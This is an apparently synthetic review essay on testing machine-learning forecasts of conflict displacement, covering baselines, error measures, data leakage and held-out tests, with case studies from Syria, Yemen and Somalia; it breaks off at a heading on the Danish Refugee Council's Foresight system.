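# Testing machine-learning forecasts of displacement when new conflicts break out

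## What displacement forecasts predict and how they are tested

Displacement forecasting means estimating in advance how many people will flee their homes because of war, persecution or disaster, where they will leave from and when. Humanitarian field offices do this routinely, often by expert guess, when they plan the coming months and request supplies. Over the past decade, researchers and some aid agencies have added machine learning. They fit a model to records of past displacement and data on factors such as fighting, food prices and politics, then apply it to present conditions. Agencies would most like to know whether they can trust such a model when war starts in a new place with little or no displacement on record, or on a scale that the records do not contain, but this is hard to judge from the model's published accuracy.

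According to Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*, an article on aid that starts before people flee, displacement models "do not necessarily seek to predict entirely new crises". Many instead identify places where familiar causes of flight are persisting or getting worse. Such models are sensible to build, but a planner can learn little from a good score on ongoing crises about how well a model will forecast a new one, unless the test included some new crises.

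### Stocks, flows and horizons

A displacement stock is the number of people living in displacement on a given date. A displacement flow is the number of movements during a period, and one person can be counted more than once. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), which compiles global figures on people displaced inside their own countries, publishes both, and they can differ greatly. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* (2026) reports that Israeli military operations and evacuation orders caused about ten million movements in Iran in June 2025, most of them out of Tehran. IDMC had never before recorded conflict displacement in Iran, and it assumed that everyone went home after the twelve-day war. The episode therefore adds about ten million to the year's flow and nothing to the stock at the end of December. A forecast of year-end stocks could have missed these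 movements completely without scoring any worse.

Stocks and flows can also move in opposite directions. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the stock of people displaced by conflict fell from 6.2 million to 4.3 million during 2025, while the flow reached a record 9.7 million. Part of the fall came from forced returns, after the armed group M23 dismantled most of the displacement sites around Goma.

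Next year's stock of displaced people equals this year's stock plus new arrivals, minus returns and other exits, plus or minus any statistical revisions. In the notes to its *Forced displacement flow dataset*, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, advises against estimating flows by subtracting one year's stock from the next, because arrivals and departures can cancel out and because a better estimation method can change the stock when nobody has moved. UNHCR also lists births, deaths and resettlement among the things this calculation leaves out. A model trained on differences between stocks is therefore fitted partly to statistical revisions.

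It also matters which displaced population a forecast covers. An internally displaced person (IDP) has fled but remains inside their own country, whereas a refugee has crossed a border. UNHCR counts asylum-seekers, who have applied for protection abroad and await a decision, as a separate category. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, doubt that a single model can capture both internal and international flight well, because border restrictions make the patterns different. Iran's ten million movements were all internal, so a model of refugee flows does not cover them.

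Forecasts also differ in horizon, the time between the day a forecast is issued and the date it refers to. *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) describes a UNHCR model with horizons of one, three and six months, and cites earlier work that forecast European asylum applications up to four weeks ahead. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) covers cumulative displacement one to three years ahead. The useful horizon depends on what the agency needs the forecast for. If supplies take six weeks to order, as in an example from Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, a two-month forecast makes sense.

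Short-horizon forecasts can look accurate on average even when they miss the start of displacement in a new war. Suppose fighting breaks out in March and a model issues monthly forecasts one month ahead. The April forecast may be excellent because it already draws on data about people who fled in March. Only the March forecast had to anticipate the onset, meaning the start of large displacement in a place with little or none in the recent past. If that forecast fails, the failure barely shows in the average of the year's twelve forecasts.

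### Baselines

An error of 50,000 people might be superb or dreadful, depending on how large an error a trivial method would have made. The usual trivial method is the persistence forecast, also called last observation carried forward, which repeats the latest value:

ŷ(t+h) = y(t)

Here y(t) is the observed value at time t, h is the horizon, and the hat marks a forecast. A historical-mean forecast instead uses the average of past values, (y(1) + … + y(t)) / t, or of those in a recent window. A trend forecast adds the recent average change per period, d, for each period ahead, giving y(t) + h × d.

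These simple benchmarks are harder to beat than they look. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (2026), a paper on university enrolments, notes that they can rival complex methods when data are short and when the series undergoes structural change. Displacement data have both problems. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, or in how people measure it, so that past patterns stop applying. A new war or a new way of counting displaced people can be a structural break. Persistence, which repeats the last observed value, misses the break itself but starts from the new level one period later. A historical mean continues to reflect conditions before the break for years, as does any model that relies heavily on long averages.

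The share of a baseline's error that a model removes is its skill:

Skill = 1 − (model error / baseline error)

A skill of 100% means perfect forecasts, zero means no better than the baseline, and negative values mean worse. The figure depends heavily on which baseline the modeller picks. In the Somali test that Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz report, the best machine-learning model for forecasting one month ahead had a skill of about 27% over persistence but only about 2% over the mean of all months so far. Quoting only the comparison with persistence would have misled readers. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz tried 70 benchmarks, far more than is normal.

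A persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed flow, is very easy to beat at the onset of a conflict. Huynh and Basu (2018), in *Forecasting Internally Displaced Population Migration Patterns in Syria and Yemen*, found that their baselines produced many erroneous zeros because they had nothing to project for places without earlier arrivals. If the last observed flow is zero, the persistence error equals the whole exodus and almost any positive forecast improves on it, so the size of the skill matters far more than its sign. For example, a forecast of 1,000 movements for Iran in June 2025 would have had a positive skill of only 0.01%.

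### Measuring the error

For n forecasts, with yᵢ as the outcome and ŷᵢ as the forecast, the three common measures of error are:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) = √( (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = (100/n) × Σ ( |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ )

MAE is the average miss, in people. RMSE is also in people, but squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one miss of 100,000 counts as much as a hundred misses of 10,000. MAPE measures misses as a percentage of the outcome, so a forecast of 150 arrivals when 100 came counts the same as a forecast of 15,000 when 10,000 came. It is undefined when the outcome is zero, which makes it unusable for many flows. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz also point out that the error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low but has no limit when it is too high. Choosing models by MAPE therefore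 favours those that forecast too low, which is the wrong bias for predicting a surge, a sudden large rise in displacement.

Taking logarithms of the flow before fitting also reduces the influence of spikes. On a log scale, forecasting 1,000 instead of 100 is the same size of error as forecasting 100 instead of 10, so the fit depends mainly on ordinary months.

An invented example shows how widely the measures can differ. A country has a displacement stock of 1,000,000 at the start of a year. A model forecasts 1,050,000 for the end of the year, and the persistence forecast is 1,000,000. The stock rises to 1,100,000 if the year is fairly calm and to 2,000,000 if war breaks out.

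| | Calm year | War |
|---|---|---|
| Actual stock at year's end | 1,100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Model's error | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Model's error as a share of the actual stock | 4.5% | 47.5% |
| Share of the increase that the model missed | 50% | 95% |
| Persistence error | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model's skill over persistence | 50% | 5% |

An error of 4.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because persistence, which involves no modelling, is off by only 9.1%. Most of the people in the stock were already there in January, so they are easy to predict. Agencies have to find new tents for the increase, and the model missed half of it. In the war column, the same forecast is nearly useless.

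Even the 50% may overstate the model's skill. If the stock had been 950,000 a year earlier, a trend forecast would also be 1,050,000, and the model's skill over trend would be zero in both columns.

Averaging across countries makes the problem worse. In a set of twenty such countries, nineteen calm and one at war, the model misses 950,000 people in the country at war, as many as in the other nineteen combined. Yet its MAPE across all twenty is only 6.7%, and its skill over persistence, measured with MAE, is about 34%. Small percentage errors on stocks can hide a failure to predict change. The only way to avoid this is to score the change itself and to score new wars separately.

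### Rare events and probabilities

Some systems forecast whether an event will happen, such as a surge in refugee flows, rather than an exact number. Accuracy is not a useful measure for surge forecasts because surges are rare. In Henningsen's data, they make up roughly 3% of the monthly observations, so a model that never predicted one would be right about 97% of the time.

Two better measures are recall, the share of actual surges that the model flagged, and precision, the share of its warnings that came true. If 1,000 country-months contain 30 surges and a model issues 60 warnings, 15 of them correct, its recall is 50% and its precision is 25%. Lowering the probability threshold for issuing a warning catches more surges but usually adds false alarms. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off in one number. The area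 is 1 for a perfect ranking and about the base rate for a random one, which is 0.03 in this example, so an area of 0.3 would be a substantial improvement on chance.

Many papers report a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of quiet months that the model wrongly flagged. Random ranking scores 0.5 on this measure. In the example, the model wrongly flagged only 4.6% of quiet months (45 of 970), yet three out of four warnings were false. Henningsen chose between models by the area under the precision-recall curve for roughly this reason.

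Probability forecasts are usually judged by two standard scores, the Brier score and log loss, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the average, over all forecasts, of −ln(p) when the event happened and −ln(1 − p) when it did not. The scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a forecast gives a 1% chance to a surge that then happens, its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Its log loss is 4.6, and this would grow without limit as the stated probability approached zero.

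When surges are rare, even an uninformative forecast gets a Brier score and log loss that look good. If surges occur in 3% of country-months, a forecast of 3% for every country in every month would get a Brier score of 0.029 and a log loss of 0.13. Its calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would also be excellent, but it would not show where the next surge was coming. Probability scores therefore need a baseline just as much as errors measured in numbers of people do.

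There is still a good case for using probabilistic forecasts for new wars. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) make this case in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* for deaths in armed conflict, which their VIEWS early-warning project forecasts. Before a large war in a place with little earlier violence, the best single-number forecast tends to be near zero, because tension can last a long time without turning into fighting. A probability distribution can show a low but alarming risk that the single number hides. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths, with no deaths otherwise, gives an average of only 1.2.

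The rarity also affects what a model learns. In *The geometry of conflict*, Schincariol (2026) uses monthly deaths in small grid cells across Africa and the Middle East. Only 0.2% of these observations are above zero, and Schincariol finds that most models produce vague, smoothed output from such data. Schincariol's method first locates zones that had deaths in the previous twelve months, then searches history for similar patterns. It beats the VIEWS benchmark, but it has nothing to match in places with no recent deaths.

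### Random splits and rolling origins

Any of these measures can make a model look better than it is if the test is flawed. The weakest test holds out no data. *CERES* (2026), a paper on a warning system for food crises, reports that the system flagged all four severe crises in a historical check. The paper adds that this is no evidence that the system can predict future crises, because the modellers already knew about those four when they set its coefficients.

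In random cross-validation, researchers shuffle the observations, fit the model to most of them, score it on the rest and repeat with a new shuffle. *Learning drivers of climate-induced human migrations with Gaussian processes* (2020) used this design for displacement by floods and storms, with 100 random splits into 75% for training and 25% for testing. The design is defensible there because the paper mainly aimed to rank the causes of displacement, but it provides poor evidence about forecasting. If May and July are in the training data, the model can estimate June largely by interpolating between them. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (2026), a study of harvests in Sierra Leone, explains that random splits let information pass between the held-out years and neighbouring years, so the evaluation no longer simulates a forecast. Random splits also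 show almost nothing about how a model would perform in a new conflict, because the training set will nearly always include other months of the conflict being tested.

In a rolling-origin test, the modeller makes a hindcast, which is a forecast for a past date using only earlier data, then extends the training period by a step and makes the next one. The rice paper trains on 2000–2017 to predict 2018, retrains on 2000–2018 to predict 2019, and continues to 2024, which gives seven forecasts. Huynh and Basu did the same by month. This test is standard in forecasting and measures how well a method would have served someone who used it month after month.

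A hindcast shows how a model handles a new war only if one broke out during the test months. Huynh and Basu's Syrian data begin in January 2016, almost five years into the war, so every hindcast there concerns a conflict already under way. A rolling-origin test over many countries and years will include some outbreaks, perhaps a handful, which the modeller has to score separately.

Hindcasts can also make uncertainty estimates look more reliable than they are. In *Bayesian Projection of Extant Refugee and Asylum Seeker Populations* (2024), Susmann and Raftery assume that current refugee crises will follow a shape similar to earlier ones. Their validation suggests good calibration at several horizons, but they note that their stated uncertainty excludes the possibility of a structural break, a change in the dynamics of displacement. The intervals may be accurate for the crises the model covers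 and still be far too narrow for a war unlike those before it.

### Leakage

A test that trains a model on earlier data and evaluates it on later data can still suffer from leakage, which is the use, in training or tuning, of information that a forecaster could not have had on the day of the forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reports of errors from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers, and found leakage in every field. They then re-ran published work on predicting civil war, which is closely related to displacement forecasting. Every paper in their review that claimed complex machine learning beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. With the errors fixed, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Perhaps most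 worrying, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

Gaps are common in displacement data, and filling them can leak later information into a forecast. If a modeller replaces a missing March figure with the average of February and April, a forecast made in March already uses April data. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz avoided this by carrying only earlier values forward. Standardising variables over the whole dataset before splitting it causes a milder version of the same problem.

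Contemporaneous predictors can also give a model information that was not available when the forecast was due. A model that estimates June's displacement from June's battle deaths may explain June quite well, but nobody has those figures in May. Publication delays further limit which data a forecast can use. Huynh and Basu reasoned that market prices take time to collect and share, so they used prices from three months earlier, such as January's prices for the April forecast. Henningsen lags most variables by the full forecast horizon and, for conflict, uses another system's forecast for the target month. This is legitimate if that conflict forecast existed at the time. A version regenerated later with a newer conflict model may contain information about the war that was not yet available. Some predictors are stand-ins for the outcome itself. For example, the number of open camps predicts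 displacement very well because agencies open camps after people arrive.

Revised data are harder to deal with, because agencies correct their official figures long after the event, and those corrections leak later information into the test. UNHCR describes its flow statistics as less frequent than its operational data but more carefully curated, which makes them useful for history but a poor record of what anyone knew at the time. Hegre and colleagues had final death counts for the years up to 2023 but only provisional "candidate" counts for early 2024. A hindcast that uses the final counts gives the model more accurate data than any forecaster had, and the advantage is probably greatest in the first weeks of a war, when reports are least accurate. The remedy is to archive the data as they stood on each date and test on those copies.

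Finally, Henningsen tunes the model's probabilities on the test data so that the proportions of surges and quiet months come close to those in the months being predicted. In live use, nobody knows those proportions in advance. The effect on the published scores may be small, but it affects the model's calibration, and the adjustment depends on the share of surges, which would jump in a year of new wars.

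### Whole countries held out, and forecasts made in advance

In a held-out-country test, the modeller removes an entire country or conflict from the training data and then forecasts displacement there. Of the tests on past data, this one comes closest to forecasting displacement in a new war. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz call forecasting for a setting absent from the training data the "cold start" problem, and in 2022 they listed as an open question whether a model trained in one setting would work in a newly emerging crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when researchers test a model in one place and claim the result for others.

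There is a decent argument that models can transfer from one country to another. Before 1994, by UNHCR's figures, the refugee flow out of Rwanda had never exceeded 250,000 in a year. In 1994 more than 2.3 million people fled. A random forest, a popular method that averages the outcomes of similar past cases, cannot predict a number above the largest in its training data. If it had been trained to predict yearly flows using only Rwanda's history, its forecast for 1994 would have been below 250,000. A model trained on all countries would also have had data on Afghanistan's nearly 2.4 million refugees in 1981. But it could have predicted a similar number for Rwanda only if the inputs for Rwanda in early 1994 resembled those for Afghanistan in 1981.

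What a test shows depends on which data the model receives and which conflicts are tested. Suppose a test excludes Sudan from the training data and forecasts displacement from the war that began there in April 2023. If the model still receives Sudan's displacement for the previous month as an input, then from May onwards it is following a crisis that has already started, and only the first forecasts test the onset. If the training data include other countries in 2024, the model has information from after the war began. If they include South Sudan, they still reflect some of the war's effects, because IDMC counts more than 256,000 people who had fled to South Sudan from abroad, mainly from Sudan, and were living in displacement there in 2025. A strict test removes the country, close neighbours to which people flee, and all data from after the forecast date. It also covers every onset in the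 records, so that nobody can select only those the model forecast well. That leaves rather few cases, so the average results will be rough.

A prospective forecast is published before anyone can know the outcome, so it cannot use information from the future. The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge is a good model of how to test such forecasts. Thirteen teams had to submit their final forecasts by 23 June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Because one year contains few events and scores vary a great deal from year to year, the organisers also asked for hindcasts of every year from 2018 to 2023 and supplied a separate set of input data for each window. Prospective tests are generally slow, and a quiet year provides almost no evidence about how well a model forecasts new wars. They are also weak evidence if a group can publish many forecasts and later cite only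 the one that came true, so every forecast must be on record, along with the version of the model that produced it.

In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of conflict deaths, a simple forecast of no change beat most of the entries on common measures. Hegre and colleagues report that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. Predicting deaths is different from predicting displacement, because people may flee before many have died or stay through heavy fighting. But a displacement model that uses conflict forecasts as an input will tend to miss such outbreaks too, unless its other data show signs of danger earlier.

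## Monthly flight between provinces in Syria, Yemen and Somalia

Two early projects tested machine-learning forecasts of displacement within countries, one in Syria and Yemen and the other in Somalia. Readers can calculate each model's skill against more than one baseline from the published tables. The results vary a good deal with the choice of baseline and with whether errors are measured in people or in logarithms.

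### Syria and Yemen

When Huynh and Basu released their paper in 2018, they knew of no earlier attempt to model flows of internally displaced people (IDPs). Their monthly counts for Syria (January 2016 to December 2017) came from the UN's humanitarian coordination office, and those for Yemen (January 2014 to September 2017) came from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency. Each observation is the number of people who moved from one province to another, or within a single province, in one month. Syria has 1,505 observations, averaging 3,099 people, and Yemen has 3,563, averaging 564. The flows vary widely, with a standard deviation about four times the average in Syria and five times in Yemen.

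The models forecast each flow from the date, the length of the route and the previous month's flow along it. They also used food and fuel prices, wages (for Syria only) and the number of violent events at both ends of the route. Prices and wages came from three months earlier, and the event counts from both one and three months earlier. Yemen's price data had gaps in 46% of cases, which Huynh and Basu filled with the median for the same month, a method that needs no later data. The conflict measure is weaker because it relies on one event database up to 2016 and another from 2017, so the measurement changed in the middle of the test. Huynh and Basu also standardised each database's counts over its whole span, which is a mild form of leakage.

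The study compared six models with persistence and the historical mean in a rolling-origin test, forecasting one month ahead each time. The table shows three of the six models and their skill relative to persistence, calculated from the published root mean squared errors (RMSE).

| | Syria: RMSE, people | Syria: skill, people | Syria: skill, logs | Yemen: RMSE, people | Yemen: skill, people | Yemen: skill, logs |
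|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 10,661 | 0% | 0% | 1,413 | 0% | 0% |
| Historical mean | 10,587 | 1% | −7% | 1,332 | 6% | −42% |
| Linear mixed-effects model | 10,074 | 5% | 23% | 1,176 | 17% | 11% |
| Random forest | 9,577 | 10% | 26% | 1,140 | 19% | 17% |
| Neural network | 10,283 | 4% | 21% | 1,589 | −12% | 3% |

When error is measured in people, the random forest's error was about 10% lower than persistence's in Syria and about 20% lower in Yemen. Compared with the historical mean, the stronger baseline on this measure, its error was still about 10% lower in Syria but only 14% lower in Yemen. It had the lowest RMSE of the six models in both countries, but Huynh and Basu picked it as the best after seeing these same test results, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

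The linear mixed-effects model, a regression that lets the relationships differ between provinces, achieved most of the random forest's gain in Yemen and about half of it in Syria. Huynh and Basu write that their machine-learning models beat the baselines. Most of them did, but the neural network did worse than both baselines in Yemen.

These forecasts had large errors in absolute terms. The random forest's RMSE in Syria was about three times the average flow. Its mean absolute error was 2,238 people, against 2,577 for persistence. Huynh and Basu give no margin of error for any of these scores, and a few very large movements can dominate an RMSE, so a 10% difference may be less reliable than it looks.

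### People or logarithms

In the abstract of the 2019 journal version, Huynh and Basu report that the random forest beat the best baseline by 26% in Syria and 17% in Yemen, measured by the RMSE of the logarithm of the flow. The abstract gives none of the figures in people. Both percentages are correct, but the 26% does not mean that an agency would be wrong about 26% fewer people.

A logarithmic error measures the factor by which a forecast was wrong. Suppose 40,000 people flee along one route and 200 along another. Persistence forecasts 10,000 and 20, and a model forecasts 12,000 and 100. Measured in people, the model's skill is only 7%, because it still misses 28,000 people on the large route. On the log scale its skill is 48%, mostly because it was wrong by a factor of two on the small route, where persistence was wrong by a factor of ten. The improvement on the small route would make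 little difference to an agency that had to house the 40,000.

If the logarithms are natural, persistence's RMSE of 2.01 for Syria is like being wrong by a factor of about 7.5 every time, and the random forest's 1.49 is like being wrong by a factor of about 4.4.

Part of the gap between 10% and 26% in Syria probably comes from routes with no earlier record, for which the baselines forecast zero. If 500 people then arrive by such a route, the error is small compared with an RMSE of over 10,000 people. On a log scale, with the zero counted as one person because zero has no logarithm, the forecast is too low by a factor of 500.

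Using a log scale doesn't always make the more complex model look better, though. In Yemen, the random forest's skill was slightly lower in logs than in numbers of people. The historical mean beat persistence by 6% in numbers of people but lost to it by 42% in logs. The neural network did worse than persistence in numbers of people but slightly better in logs. The choice of scale can therefore change which method does better as well as the size of its lead.

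There is a case for reporting log errors too. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that log errors approximate percentage errors and give large and small counts similar weight. When they rescored European COVID-19 forecasts this way, the ranking of the models changed, and the penalty for missing the start of an upswing increased. That would be useful for displacement, where the first signs of an onset may be small. But part of their argument depends on epidemics growing exponentially, and there is no general reason to expect displacement to follow that pattern. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues recommend using log scores alongside ordinary ones.

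Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz also give a practical reason to count small flows. A region that usually receives 10,000 people a month may be ready for more, while a region that receives very few may struggle with an extra 50. This is a fair reason to look at both scales, but I would not want an agency to rely on it alone, because the amount of food and number of tents needed depend on how many people arrive.

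Huynh and Basu scored their models on logarithms and also fitted every model to the logarithm of the flow, then converted the forecasts back into people. Fitting this way makes the forecasts lower than the average flow. If a route is equally likely to carry 100 people or 10,000, the average is 5,050, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1,000. If the random forest's errors in Syria follow a bell curve on the log scale, the average flow there would be about three times the converted forecast. An agency that added up such forecasts across routes would order far too few supplies.

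Huynh and Basu acknowledge the bias but accept it because the converted forecasts generally scored better. For the random forest, the benefit came almost entirely in ordinary months. Training it directly on numbers of people raised its mean absolute error by at least half in both countries, which would have made its error larger than both baselines'. But its RMSE, which depends mainly on the largest movements, rose by only 20 people in Syria and fell by 27 in Yemen.

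### Onsets and surges in the Syrian and Yemeni tests

Yemen's data begin in January 2014, more than a year before a Saudi-led coalition started bombing the country in March 2015. The test starts in late 2015, with month 23 of 44, so the models already had this major escalation in their training data. The test months also seem to have been much calmer. The historical mean explained just 8% of the variation in the test, yet its RMSE was only 1,332 people, compared with a standard deviation of 2,912 for all Yemeni flows.

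Huynh and Basu started testing at the fifth month in Syria and the 23rd in Yemen because every province had appeared in the data by then. This is a sensible way to make the scores comparable, but it means that a province's first appearance in the records always falls before the test, and that is the closest thing to an onset in these data.

They also dropped every month in which a route had no recorded flow, because they could not tell whether nobody had moved or surveyors had been unable to get in. They argue that aid workers can't reach areas closed to surveyors either, so forecasts for those areas would be of little use. That is reasonable for this month's deliveries but less so for planning, because access can reopen and agencies can store supplies nearby. Syria's 14 provinces give 196 possible routes, or 4,704 combinations of route and month over two years, and the data cover about a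 third of these. The models only had to estimate how many people moved where some people did. In live use, a forecaster would also have to predict which routes would stay empty. The test leaves out the empty routes that persistence would have forecast correctly.

The random forest followed the general trend in each province but sometimes missed sudden spikes. Huynh and Basu suggest that this is partly because the conflict measure counts violent events without regard to their size, so a skirmish counts as much as an assault on a city. They don't score the spikes separately, but they report how often each model correctly forecast whether a flow would rise. The random forest did so 70% of the time in Syria and 74% in Yemen. Persistence never forecasts a rise, so its scores of 59% and 60% should be the shares of flows that did not rise. These scores don't show how well the models forecast surges,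 because a rise of one person counts as much as a rise of 50,000.

The previous month's flow was the strongest predictor, followed by distance. Food prices and conflict were also important. A model that depends so much on the previous month's flow has little information for forecasting flight in the first month of a war.

Huynh and Basu fitted separate models to Syria and Yemen and never trained a model on one country to forecast the other. Others could try this fairly easily with their published data and code, after removing wages, which the Yemeni data lack. In the supplement to the journal version, they explain that they used statistical models because these crises had lasted long enough to produce large datasets, and they suggest that simulations may be more helpful for new crises with little data. Their results are decent evidence that machine learning can improve somewhat on simple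 forecasts in a long war.

### Somalia

UNHCR's innovation service started Project Jetson to forecast arrivals of internally displaced people in Somalia, where about a fifth of the population was displaced at the end of 2018. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative, later helped extend the forecasts from one month to three and built an internal dashboard for comparing the models. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz describe the work as a case study within a general framework for displacement modelling.

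The framework sets out nine decisions: the unit of analysis, the time horizon, the target, the predictors, the treatment of missing data, the type of model, model selection, the performance measure and the deployment plan. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz argue that modellers mostly make these decisions without knowing the full range of options, and borrow methods from fields with different goals. The Somali team's choices differed from Huynh and Basu's in several ways that affect the scores.

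| | Syria and Yemen | Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One route in one month | One region in one month |
| Horizon | One month | One and three months |
| Training target | Logarithm of the flow | Number of arrivals |
| Months with no recorded movement | Dropped | Dropped |
| Models | Separate for each country | One for all 18 regions |
| Test | Refitted each month | Fitted once, then tested on 20 months |
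| Baselines tried | 2 | 70 |

The target was the number of arrivals in each region. It included people who had moved within the region because UNHCR wanted to plan for everyone newly in need. The counts came from interviews at checkpoints and camps. They averaged 3,036 per region per month, but the median was 657. Banadir, which contains the capital, Mogadishu, averaged 10,552, and Nugaal averaged 474. Staff considered one to three months the right lead time for preparing a response.

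The predictors included conflict incidents and deaths, rainfall, river levels, cases of cholera and measles, wages, and the prices of goods such as goats, charcoal and drums of water. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz pooled the regions into one model, which increased the data from 116 months for a single region to 2,088 combinations of region and month. The model's inputs also identified each region, so pooling is not evidence that the model would work in a region absent from the training data.

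Field staff told the team that accuracy mattered most in the busiest regions, so the team did not take logarithms. They trained the models on data up to December 2018 and tested them on data from January 2019 to August 2020. Some of the models' errors on the test months are listed below, again as RMSE in people.

| | One month ahead | Three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a simple neural network) | 6,288 | 6,669 |
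| Mean of all months so far | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| Random forest | 6,471 | 6,754 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 6,555 | 7,195 |
| Mean of the last 12 months | 6,632 | 6,774 |
| Value 12 months earlier | 8,487 | 8,537 |
| Persistence | 8,594 | not reported |

In Somalia, the random forest beat persistence by 25% at one month, a larger margin than in Syria or Yemen when errors are measured in people. But it was slightly worse than the mean of all months so far, and at three months no machine-learning model beat that mean. Huynh and Basu's random forest did beat a historical mean, which makes their result somewhat more convincing, although they tried only one version of that mean and the Somalia team tuned theirs.

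The comparison slightly favored the mean, which was updated with new data during the 20 test months while the machine-learning models' fitted relationships stayed fixed. Refitting the models each month, as Huynh and Basu did, might have narrowed the gap.

The LSTM's results show why forecasting models should not be judged by their scores on training data. On its training months, its one-month error was 1,377, a skill of 82% over the mean of all months so far, but on the test months its skill was −2%. It had fitted the peculiarities of the past, including the spikes, and could not forecast new ones. The other leading models generally underestimated the spikes even in the training data.

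As in Syria and Yemen, the scoring excluded the cases most like an onset. The Somalia team treated months with no recorded arrivals as missing, because they could not tell whether nobody had arrived or nobody had been there to count. In Sanaag, the region with the most gaps, 53% of months were missing. The team then scored only the cases in which every model and baseline could produce a forecast. This ruled out any region with a gap in the previous 23 months, including any where displacement had just begun after a quiet period.

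Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz found it difficult to choose a single best model because errors differed much more between regions than between models, so they ranked the models within each region. The best machine-learning models tended to do well in regions with a lot of displacement, such as Banadir, and worse than simple baselines in regions with little, such as Awdal. One would expect this pattern from models trained to reduce errors measured in numbers of people.

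Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz conclude that past averages predict displacement fairly well, at least when judged by RMSE, and that their own models needed more work before deployment. They still favour machine learning because a model with data on conflict and prices might predict unusual displacement, which an average never can. This is a good reason to continue the research, but their models showed little sign of this ability in the test. They propose training models specifically to detect large changes and scoring performance on spikes separately.

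They also point out that the fairest baseline would be the forecast field staff would have made without a model. Aid organisations rarely write those forecasts down, so nobody could make the comparison. On the project's public code page, UNHCR describes the predictions as an indication of potential movements and declines to endorse their accuracy.

### Later work in Somalia

Zens and Thalheimer (2025), in *The Short-Term Dynamics of Conflict-Driven Displacement*, used weekly counts from the same UNHCR monitoring network for 74 districts between 2017 and 2023. They cite the weak gains in the earlier Somali work as a reason to try an alternative to black-box machine learning. Their statistical model splits displacement into a part linked to conflict and a part linked to everything else. The conflict part covers the week of an attack, the four weeks before it, when people may leave in anticipation,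 and the eight weeks after. The other part includes a slowly changing trend for each district and influences common to several districts, such as drought.

Zens and Thalheimer found that displacement responds quickly to conflict, and that their model beat standard benchmarks in short-term forecasts. This improves on the case study and suggests that a model built around how people flee can do better than a general-purpose one. However, the model covers a country with a long record of displacement. A forecaster using it live would not know next month's attacks, and would have to predict them or leave out the anticipation effect. The model also uses the logarithm of displacement, and it treats the 30% of district-weeks without a reported count as missing at random, which is doubtful where fighting keeps observers away.

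Aid agencies now use displacement forecasts for Somalia. IOM's *Somalia Movement Projections Analysis Overview Sheet* (2024) describes a joint system with the Danish Refugee Council that projects displacement by district for the next three months. The system feeds a conflict forecast and a seasonal climate outlook into a statistical model of past displacement. DG ECHO's *Somalia* (2025), a bulletin from the European Commission's humanitarian department, reports a projected increase of over 230,000 IDPs between April and June 2025, to a total of 4.1 million. If that projection had come true, a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have been within about 6% of the total.

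The system gives a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. IOM notes that this holds only if the conflict and climate scenarios are roughly right, and that the method assumes past relationships will continue. An unexpected war would make the conflict scenario wrong and quite possibly change those relationships.

Large movements have remained hard to forecast. UNHCR's *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa* (2026), which cites the Somali framework, predicts size classes instead of exact counts but still has difficulty with large spikes. A newer Somali prototype, which forecasts flood displacement one week ahead, has the same weakness. UNHCR's *CLIFDEW-GRID* (2025), a set of workshop slides, reports that the prototype overestimates displacement in events of under 100 people and underestimates it in events of over 5,000. The prototype put 82% of events in the right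 size range, but that figure mostly reflects small events, and accuracy dropped sharply for large ones.

The flood team tested the prototype on random splits of its data, a weaker design than the rolling-origin test that Huynh and Basu had used seven years earlier. The flood team planned to try the model in other countries, such as Chad and the Central African Republic, and to extend the work to displacement by armed conflict.

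## The Danish Refugee Council's national forecasts

The Danish Refugee Council, which helps to produce the Somali projections, also runs Foresight, a system that forecasts displacement from whole countries one to three years ahead. The Council built it with IBM and began using it in 2020, at first for Afghanistan and Myanmar. By the time of the Council's *Global Displacement Forecast Report 2023* (2023), Foresight covered 26 countries, the origin of about 92% of the world's displaced people. It can't forecast the start of displacement in a country it doesn't cover, and the 2026 edition, which replaces Libya with Palestine, still leaves out Iran, where about ten million movements took place in June 2025.

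Each forecast gives the total number of people from a country who will be displaced at the end of the year. This total combines internally displaced people, refugees and asylum-seekers, and is not broken down by destination. Because it includes people who were already displaced, a forecast can have a small percentage error and still fail to predict new flight.

### How Foresight works

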